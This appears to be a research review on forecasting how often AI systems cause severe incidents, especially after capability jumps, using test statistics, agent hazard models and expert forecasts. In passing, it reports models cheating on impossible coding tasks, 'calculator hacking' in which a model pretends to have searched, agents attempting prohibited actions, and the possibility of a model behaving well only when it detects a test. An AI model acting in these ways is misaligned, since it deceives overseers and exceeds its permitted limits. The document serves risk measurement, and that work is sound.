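AI incident rates may have changed when capabilities jumped. If earlier models lacked the skill to break into real systems, years without such an incident are almost no evidence about how often models with that skill will cause one. But the five cases don't yield a reliable rate. Some may share a cause, and one company's disclosure can prompt others to search their own logs, so incidents that became public around the same time may have happened at different times. At least two took place in tests, where models may have more freedom than ordinary users would give them, and it is unknown how many hours of comparable testing took place. The accounts describe intrusions, not deaths or billion-dollar losses. For now, these cases are better treated as the first recorded events of a new type than as proof that an existing rate of severe incidents has risen.

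## Can tests before release stand in for a record that does not yet exist?

A newly released model has no incident history, so early estimates of its incident rate have to come from older models or from tests. Tests can estimate how often a model gives common kinds of bad replies, usually to within a factor of about five. They are much less reliable for failures too rare to appear in testing, which may include most of those that lead to severe incidents.

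### What can zero failures rule out?

The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the probability of failure per use. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests that closely match real use and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the probability of failure could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. If the true probability were one in a million, the developer would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures in the tests, yet a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures. To show with 95% confidence that a billion uses should produce no more than one failure on average, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

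Developers and researchers do report finding no failures in much smaller tests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one study that found no cases of a misbehaviour in 2,800 runs, which rules out only rates above about 1 in 930. Finding no failures also makes models hard to compare. In the paper's own example, a small model typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs before or after safety training, and the researchers needed a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had helped.

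Trying each prompt only once also hides failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it answered once, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* found that models with similar scores on brief tests could fail at quite different rates when prompts were repeated. It also warns that repeated replies may not be fully independent, in which case 10,000 tests provide less information than the formulas imply.

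### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring how close it comes to causing a failure. The method has five steps:

1. Collect m test queries from the same distribution as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. For each query, estimate p, the probability that the model's reply shows the bad behaviour. The analyst can sample many replies and count, or calculate the probability of a particular piece of text directly from the model.
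3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and puts very small probabilities on a more manageable scale.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Treat the i-th highest as the level that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries would reach, and fit a straight line relating the logarithm of that share to the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

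The straight line comes from extreme value theory. It is correct if the scores have an exponential tail.

In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, suppose that 1 query in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has at least one in ten thousand. On the fitted line, each further tenfold step in rarity then shrinks ln p by a third:

| Rarity of the query | Failure probability | Source |
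|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | tests |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | tests |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |

If the line held throughout, a billion uses would produce about 1,300 failures. More than 60% of them would come from the riskiest 0.01% of queries. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of those, so most of the estimate depends on the extrapolation.

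Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. For the dangerous-information requests, forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

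Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but is only a proxy for harmful replies in general. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term, and its forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues generated the queries about each substance by giving a language model a single instruction, so the queries were probably more alike than those from real users. The simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

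### Forecasts that were too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real prompts. They used 85,601 English prompts that are marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset, and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. They fitted the line to 44 prompts at a time and compared the forecast with results on larger sets. For all eleven language models, the forecast of the highest failure probability was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend from smaller to larger models.

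Those factors overstate the usual error because they come from the deployment size at which each model's forecast was least accurate. The test set of 44 prompts is also small, and an offensive first word is a mild failure. But underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, and they occurred for all eleven models, which is good reason not to treat such a forecast as an upper limit.

The researchers trace the errors to three sources. The first is chance variation in which queries end up in the test set, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high when the line uses ten scores. The second is a tail heavier than the line implies, which makes the forecast too low. The third is a rare, risky kind of query that the test set lacks. If one query in a thousand is of that kind, 44 test prompts have a 96% chance of containing none, while 10,000 uses would include about ten. A better curve cannot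 fix this if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, measure the error in predicting deployment failures from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce that error. The model could become more predictable by becoming riskier, so to discourage this, their main version uses only adjustments that should lower an input's risk. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely.

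The first attempt on the toxic prompts ruined the models, and most of the replies the researchers checked consisted of asterisks. A gentler version left ordinary replies almost entirely normal, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The approach looks useful when a developer already knows which kinds of input to worry about. But the researchers tested it only on the kinds of input they had trained on, and a capability jump may bring other kinds.

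### Making rare failures common enough to count

Importance sampling is a way to estimate a small probability without waiting for rare failures to occur. The analyst samples replies from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then gives each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the reply under the real model / its probability under the altered copy

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failing replies, divided by the number of samples. Suppose the altered copy fails in 100 of 500 samples, and the real model is a thousandth as likely as the copy to give each of those failing replies. The estimate is then 100 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 5,000. Collecting 100 failures from the real model would take about 500,000 samples. In practice the weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the total, so the reduction in samples is smaller. Angell and colleagues matched the results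 of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Reichherzer and colleagues combine importance sampling with extrapolation. They measure failures in a version of the model with its safety training reversed, then use the results to estimate how often the original model fails. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate probabilities down to about 1 in 100,000.

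These methods work only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the real one. Reichherzer and colleagues found that reweighting was sometimes far off on longer pieces of code, where failures took several forms and the altered model did not always reproduce them. Both methods also need access to the model's internals or word probabilities, which outside testers of commercial models often lack.

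Small changes in wording can also greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase harmful requests without trying to make harmful replies more likely. For one request, the chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of 25 alternatives. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in use, which depends on how people phrase their requests.

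The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* aims to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a model's internal structure, without finding any input that causes one. In its example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. Assuming the features are independent gives an estimate of 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, but if they always appeared together, the true probability would be 1 in 100. The center reported that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

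### Why an agent's failure rate depends on its step limit

An AI agent can try again after a failed attempt, but most tests stop it after a fixed number of steps and report the share of runs in which it did something forbidden. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, explains why this share is not a hazard, which is the chance that an agent still running oversteps its limits on a given attempt.

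At each attempt, the agent may overstep its limits (with probability e), finish the task properly (s), stop safely (g), or continue. These endings compete, because an agent that has finished or stopped can no longer overstep. If the probabilities stay constant and h = e + s + g, the chance of overstepping within K attempts is

(e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

Two invented agents show why the step limit matters:

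| Agent | Oversteps, per attempt | Finishes or stops safely, per attempt | Oversteps within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0% | 9.6% | 63% |
| B | 3% | 27% | 9.7% | 10% |

Agents A and B would appear equally safe in a test limited to ten attempts. Agent B is three times as likely to overstep on any one attempt, but agent A is far more dangerous in long runs because it never finishes or gives up.

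The hazard also depends on the agent's environment. Bouke writes it as e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent attempts something prohibited and b is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that environment. In one study Bouke cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. If the environment had blocked nothing, they could have carried them out in as many as 82%.

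Giving an agent a way to stop can matter just as much. In another study, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of a set of impossible coding tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a human. A cheating rate measured without that option may therefore be far too high for a product that includes it.

Published tests rarely contain enough detail to separate these effects. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited, 79 did not distinguish running out of steps from failing, and none reported everything needed to estimate the full set of hazards. An analyst with just one rate should apply it only to runs of similar length in a similar environment.

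### From a test failure to a severe incident

Even an accurate failure rate is only part of the calculation:

severe incidents = uses × failure probability × share that safeguards miss × share of those that cause severe harm

Suppose a model is used a billion times a year and each use has a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Suppose also that safeguards miss 10% of failures and that one in a thousand of the missed failures causes severe harm. The expected number of severe incidents is then 0.1 a year. If each of the three probabilities is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the expected number ranges from about 0.015 to 0.7 a year. If all three errors run in the same direction, it ranges from about 0.004 to 2.7.

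Tests often use different prompts from those real users send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI reduced this problem by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next reply. The team counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often each would occur after release. Most forecasts for three GPT-5-series models were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. Two of the three comparisons were retrospective, and for GPT-5.4 the team revised its forecasts after the release but before looking at the results.

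The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the test system and the real product. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

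Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model was given the original run, the code and past tool responses, among other aids, a judge model chose the imitation over the real run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

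A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9–100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. This shows that a model can usually spot a test, but not that it behaves better in one. However, the Alignment Research Center warns that a deceptive model could avoid causing harm whenever it suspected a test. Simulated deployments are less exposed to this problem, because they were within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations on every measure of test awareness.

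Tests can also overstate the risk to the public, because testers sometimes switch safeguards off, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July 2026. Of the 22 agent incidents that Bouke reviewed, 12 happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and only one in deployment. But developers watch their tests more closely than their customers' use, so these figures don't show that deployment is safer.

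The share of failures that cause severe harm is probably the weakest part of the calculation. None of these forecasting studies measured how often a bad reply led to real harm, and the share must vary widely between types of failure. Calculator hacking is dishonest but will seldom hurt anyone, while one successful intrusion into a hospital's systems could be a severe incident.

### What carries over from one version to the next?

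Each new model version is best treated as its own regime, at least at first. Williams and colleagues' production data show why. The table gives disallowed replies per 100,000 for five of their categories:

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
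| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The rate for self-harm changed little, while the rate for hate tripled, halved and then doubled. In the typical category, however, rates varied more within one version's deployment than between neighbouring versions, perhaps because OpenAI also changed its system prompts, although the largest changes tended to come between versions.

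The previous version's rate is still a useful starting point. Across three releases and nine of the disallowed-content categories, the simulated tests were typically off by a factor of about 1.6, and the previous rate by about 1.8. The previous rate was worse than the tests for GPT-5.1 (off by a factor of 2.4, against 1.4 for the tests), better for GPT-5.2 (1.5 against 2.1), and about as good for GPT-5.4. It makes sense to combine the two by partial pooling, with less weight on the previous rate where the test shows a large change.

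Information about how people use the models also carries over fairly well. For GPT-5.4, using conversations with the previous version caused much less error than differences between the test system and the real product. The share of failures that cause severe harm may carry over too, if the new model does the same work with the same access. That assumption becomes doubtful if the new version can act as an agent and the old one could only chat.

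A new kind of failure has no past rate to use as an estimate. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release, but it was fairly common. With about 700,000 conversations, they set the limit for reliably detecting a new misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion replies would still include 29,000 cases. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The researchers also caution that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's abilities, because old conversations may never give the model a reason to use the new ability.

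## How is the frequency of severe incidents projected across a capability jump, and how far can the result be trusted?

A projection multiplies next year's exposure by the incident rate and by the share of incidents above the severity level of interest. Trust in the result depends on the assumption behind each number.

### A worked projection

The invented record has four severe incidents in the nine years before a jump and two in the year after it. An analyst wants to know how often incidents at least ten times larger than the severity threshold will occur next year. If sizes follow a Pareto tail with index α, a share 10^(−α) of severe incidents is that large, so

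frequency = exposure × rate × 10^(−α)

The table measures exposure in years of use at the present level, so next year counts as 1 if use stays the same.

| Values used | Exposure | Rate | Share ten times larger | Incidents per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate, index 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 10% | 0.06 | 6% |
| New rate, index 1 | 1 | 2 | 10% | 0.2 | 18% |
| New rate, index 0.55 | 1 | 2 | 28% | 0.56 | 43% |

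An exposure of 1 assumes that people will use the systems as much next year as they did this year. If use doubled, all three frequencies would double.

The rate of 0.6 assumes that the jump changed nothing. The rate of 2 assumes that the old systems are out of use and that the year since the jump was typical. The 95% interval for the rate of 2 runs from 0.24 to 7.2. A power prior that gives the old record a tenth of its weight would produce a rate of 1.26, and a frequency of 0.13 for the larger incidents.

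The projection with an index of 1 assumes that the jump did not affect how quickly incidents become rarer as their size increases. The projection with an index of 0.55 assumes a much heavier tail, like the one found for nuclear accidents after 1980. Two new incidents are too few to tell which index is closer to the truth. Both projections also assume that the Pareto curve still holds at ten times the threshold.

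The index matters more as incidents get larger. Replacing the pooled rate with the new rate multiplies the frequency by 3.3 at every size. Lowering the index from 1 to 0.55 multiplies it by 2.8 for incidents ten times larger than the threshold and by 8 for those a hundred times larger. Combining both ends of the interval for the new rate with both indices gives a range of about 0.02 to 2 incidents a year at ten times the threshold.

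### When the jump is still to come

An analyst can't observe the new rate before a jump, but can multiply the current rate by an unknown ratio and give that ratio a probability distribution. A lognormal distribution with a median of 1 is a natural choice because it treats a doubling and a halving as equally likely. If its 90% range is 0.2 to 5, there is a 5% chance that the rate will fall by more than four fifths and a 5% chance that it will rise to more than five times its current level.

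The mean of this distribution is 1.6, although its median is 1. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratio's logarithm, here ln 5/1.645, or 0.98. The mean is higher because the rises and falls do not cancel. A fivefold rise adds four times the current rate, while a fall to one fifth removes only 0.8 of it. If the current rate is 2 incidents a year, the expected number after the jump is therefore 3.2, even though the analyst considers a fall as likely as a rise.

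This increase depends heavily on the width of the range:

| 90% range for the ratio | Mean ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 to 5 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 to 10 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 to 20 | 5.3 |

Unlikely outcomes have a large effect on the mean. With a range of 0.2 to 5, ratios above 5 have a 5% chance of occurring but contribute a quarter of the mean. An analyst who expects the new systems to behave better can lower the median, but the median would have to fall to 0.62 just to keep the expected frequency at its current level.

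Allowing for the unknown ratio can lower or raise the chance of at least one incident in a year, depending on the current rate. At 2 incidents a year, it lowers the chance from 86% to 79%, because a large fall in the rate would make a year without incidents likely, while a large rise could add little to a chance that is already high. At 0.2 incidents a year, it raises the chance from 18% to 24%.

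Past jumps are little help in choosing the range. To measure how much the ratio varies, an analyst needs several jumps with reliable incident rates before and after each. Even with three perfectly measured jumps, the 95% interval for σ would run from about half the estimate to six times it. With ten jumps and an estimated σ of 0.98, the mean ratio could still plausibly be from 1.3 to 4.9.

The AI incident records contain no jump with a well-measured ratio for severe incidents. OpenAI's production data cover five kinds of disallowed reply across three model changes. Those ratios run from 0.47 to 3.3, within the range of 0.2 to 5, but they describe common failures. Near misses at US nuclear plants suggest that the risk of core damage fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, which is far outside that range. The choice of range is therefore a judgement, and the analyst should also report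 results for a narrower range and a wider one.

Once the new regime has produced some data, Bayes' rule can update the ratio. The analyst multiplies the prior probability of each possible ratio by the chance of the observed count under that ratio, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the old rate was exactly 2 a year, the expected new rate after one year of data is:

| Incidents in the first year | Expected new rate |
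|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 5.1 |

At this rate, one year of data can outweigh most of the original judgement. Rarer incidents provide much less information. If the old rate were 0.2 a year, a year without an incident would lower the mean ratio only from 1.6 to 1.2. In practice the old rate is also uncertain, so the analyst should give it its own distribution.

### Extending the trend

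The simplest published projections extend the trend in incident counts. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) applies exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight, to the OECD monitor's counts from January 2018 to October 2024. Monthly counts rose from about 20 in 2018 to over 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. In the worst of the paper's three scenarios, they pass 2,500 by 2030. In the middle scenario they reach about 1,000, and in the best, strong regulation reduces them after 2025.

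This method assumes that the process behind past growth will continue, apart from the changes the scenarios impose. A jump affects the forecast only after it has affected the incident counts. Because those counts are based on news reports, the method is also subject to their reporting problems.

Cebrian and colleagues also give an example of a trend that broke. Jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards, spread until June 2023, when an update to ChatGPT made them harder to use, and then declined. An analyst who had extended the earlier trend would have forecast continued growth.

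### Asking forecasters

Human forecasters can allow for a jump before it appears in the counts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel, LEAP, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters, who have a strong record on other questions, and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. For the experts, this implies roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

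The forecasting site Metaculus covers events caused by an AI malfunction, while Manifold's prediction market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* covers incidents that result directly from an AI's actions. The table gives each forecast as a yearly frequency, calculated by assuming that incidents follow a Poisson process with a constant rate.

| Forecasters and date | Event | Chance | Implied events per year |
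|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 16% by 2031 | 0.03 |
| Forecasting site, October 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 80% before 2032 | 0.26 |
| Forecasting site, October 2025 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 40% before 2032 | 0.08 |
| Prediction market, October 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 71% by the end of 2030 | 0.24 |

The site's and the market's forecasts for the smaller event are close, but the expert panel's forecast is inconsistent with the site's. An AI malfunction that killed 1,000 people or cost $200 billion would also meet the panel's lower thresholds, so the panel's event should be more frequent. Yet the panel's forecast implies less than half the frequency that the site's does. Different people made these forecasts at different times, and at least one group must be far off.

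The site's two forecasts also imply that almost a third of the smaller disasters would be severe enough to count as the larger kind. Measured by deaths, that is a tail index of about 0.5, which means a heavier tail than for terrorist attacks (1.4) or cyber incidents (0.74). Forecasters may think that a jump could make disasters of every size much more common, which would bring the two probabilities closer together. The forecast for the larger event may also be less stable. It rose from 25% in December 2024, when Metaculus had only 36 forecasts for it, to 40% by October 2025. The forecast for the smaller event rose only from 75% in January 2025, when Metaculus had 135 forecasts for it, to 80%.

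The LEAP survey comes closest to forecasting the effect of a jump, because it asked about two different futures. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median forecasts:

| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
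| The same by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

The ratio is much larger for the catastrophe than for ordinary crime. If the experts are right, a projection that applies one ratio to incidents of every size would understate the increase in the worst ones.

Combining these conditional forecasts into an overall one requires a probability for each future. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that respondents probably misread the survey's long, complex question about AI progress. The survey team clarified the wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. An analyst should still be wary of using those answers as the probabilities.

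### Imagining the catastrophe first

Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a detailed account of a catastrophe that has never happened and have insurance underwriters estimate its probability and cost. The agency would add their figures to its risk estimate, publish the result and then write another account. The idea comes from a US government exercise in which insurers must estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

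This approach can include a new regime before it begins, because the accounts can describe harms that only future systems could cause. Carpenter and colleagues also divide the number of events of each type by the time since that type became possible, rather than by the length of the whole record. If a type became possible only a year ago, dividing by a ten-year record would give a rate ten times too low.

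They also calculate how much expected loss an analyst misses by relying on observed events alone. If imagined catastrophes have a combined frequency of 0.1 a year and an average cost of $5 billion, they add $500 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who informally allows for 30% of this would underestimate the loss by $350 million a year.

That calculation assumes the underwriters' estimates are correct on average, but nobody can check them until a catastrophe happens. Overlapping accounts could also cause the same danger to be counted twice. The method also assumes that the average loss is finite, which may not be true if the severity tail is very heavy. The approach is most useful for finding types of incident missing from the record, and less convincing for measuring how often they will occur.

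### Estimating each step towards harm

A causal risk model divides the path from an AI system to a harm into steps and estimates each one, often by asking experts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores on capability tests are inputs to such a model and cannot replace it. Harm also depends on who misuses the system, what they target and how.

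In this kind of model, a capability jump changes the chance of completing individual steps. Suppose a cyberattack has five independent steps and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one. Then 3.1% of attacks succeed. If better AI raises each chance to 60%, 7.8% succeed, so a modest improvement at each step makes successful attacks about 2.5 times as common.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps of an attack succeed or fail independently. If attackers who complete the first step always complete the rest, the success rate rises only from 50% to 60%. Touzet and colleagues warn that published risk estimates often neglect such dependencies. A causal model can also leave out how people react to the jump. Attackers may try more often when attacks become more profitable, and defenders may spend more as their losses grow.

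Other researchers ask experts for the final probability directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 types of AI risk in late 2025. The survey's examples of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming no additional safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Among the five most severe risks, AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5%.

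These estimates are hard to reconcile with LEAP's 16% chance by 2031 of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 89%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is probably lower, but it can't be below the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The survey also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy, which may explain part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

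### A model with a built-in jump

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change suddenly when a control parameter passes a critical value. In the model, this parameter varies at random and could represent computing power or the strength of attacks on a system's safeguards. Losses are zero below the critical value and can be very large above it, so the chance of a large loss cannot exceed the chance of crossing that value.

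A gradual change in the parameter can therefore cause a sharp rise in risk. If the parameter follows a bell curve centred three standard deviations below the critical value, it has a 0.13% chance of crossing it. Moving the centre up by one standard deviation raises the chance to 2.3%, about 17 times as high. A short record might contain no losses in either case.

The model shows how a clean record could be misleading, but it can't be used to estimate how often AI incidents occur. It uses no AI data, and nobody knows what the parameter should be or where its critical value lies. The argument for a heavy severity tail also has a gap, because one part of the proof assumes that losses grow without limit as the parameter falls toward its critical value, while another assumes that they grow as the parameter rises further above it. Under the second assumption, losses have a Pareto tail only if the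 parameter has one too.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful reference class for extinction by AI, since one can learn little about losing control of advanced AI from comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution.

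Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of direct examples. Scientists estimate the risk from huge asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of smaller impacts and using physics to work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and a good record of predicting elections, for example, may not carry over to predicting human extinction from AI.

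Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better. On the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

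A test in which both forecasters answered the same questions would need far fewer of them, about a hundred thousand with the logarithmic score, or about a thousand if every true probability were below 1%. The rule of three is a simpler check. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happened, the forecasts were probably too high. This check is hard to apply to AI catastrophes because 300 comparable, independent questions about them are hard to find.

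Existing estimates of extinction risk also differ widely. In a 2022 tournament reported by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The gap was wider in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together people who disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, about 170 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high overall, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast it.

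Hickman (2024) replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people make claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "negligible" hide how much they disagree. Numbers also show when people change their minds. Metaculus's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, less than two weeks before the invasion, while news articles still conflicted on whether it would happen.

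One of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows another advantage of numbers, which is that they make inconsistencies much easier to notice than words do. In it, a sceptic puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. This is a good reason to write estimates down as numbers, but a weaker reason to trust them, because consistent numbers can still be wrong.

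A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. This view concerns who should have to justify a policy and provides no evidence that the risk is low.

### Extinction and smaller disasters

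The objection is strong against precise estimates of extinction risk, because there are no past cases, the estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and nobody could score a forecast after extinction.

The objection that forecasts lack a reference class is much weaker against estimates of incidents that kill 50 people or cost a billion dollars. Transport accidents and large cyberattacks are partial reference classes that analysts can use to check whether an assumed severity tail is plausible. Such forecasts can also prove right or wrong within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree, and they accept forecasts of AI's economic effects and of its progress on well-defined tests.

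The objection still applies to the effect of a future jump. Analysts can roughly estimate the current rate from incidents and the severity share from a fitted tail. But they have no good collection of past jumps, no tested theory and no forecasters with a proven record to help them estimate the ratio between the old and new rates. A 90% range of 0.2 to 5 for that ratio makes the projected frequency uncertain by a factor of 25, before allowing for any other error. Such a projection is too uncertain to set a precise insurance premium, but it may be good enough to compare safeguards or to test whether an insurer could survive a bad year.

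### How to score a projection

A projection can be scored only if the analyst defines the outcome in advance. The definition should cover the severity threshold, the deadline, the source of the count and what makes an incident AI-related. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which reveals little about whether AI could replace workers.

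The analyst should also state which safeguards the projection assumes. A warning that was correct when the analyst made it may later look like a false alarm if it led a developer to fix the fault.

A projected count should include the probability of each possible number of incidents. In the invented record, the probability of three incidents next year is 2% under the pooled estimate of 0.6 a year and 18% under the separate estimate of 2 a year. Three incidents would therefore favour the separate estimate by about nine to one, while no incidents would favour the pooled estimate by four to one. If the true rate is 2 a year, about three years of counts would typically favour the separate estimate by 20 to one. For incidents ten times larger, with projected frequencies of 0.06 and 0.2 a year, the same strength of evidence would take about 30 years to collect.

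Analysts can learn faster by scoring each part of the projection separately. Before every major model release, they could publish a 90% range for the ratio between the new and old rates of several common failures. If the ranges are well calibrated and the results are independent, about two of every 20 ratios should fall outside their ranges, and five or more should fall outside only about 4% of the time. Over several years, this would give analysts the collection of measured jumps they now lack. However, those measurements would cover common failures, and severe incidents may respond differently to a jump.

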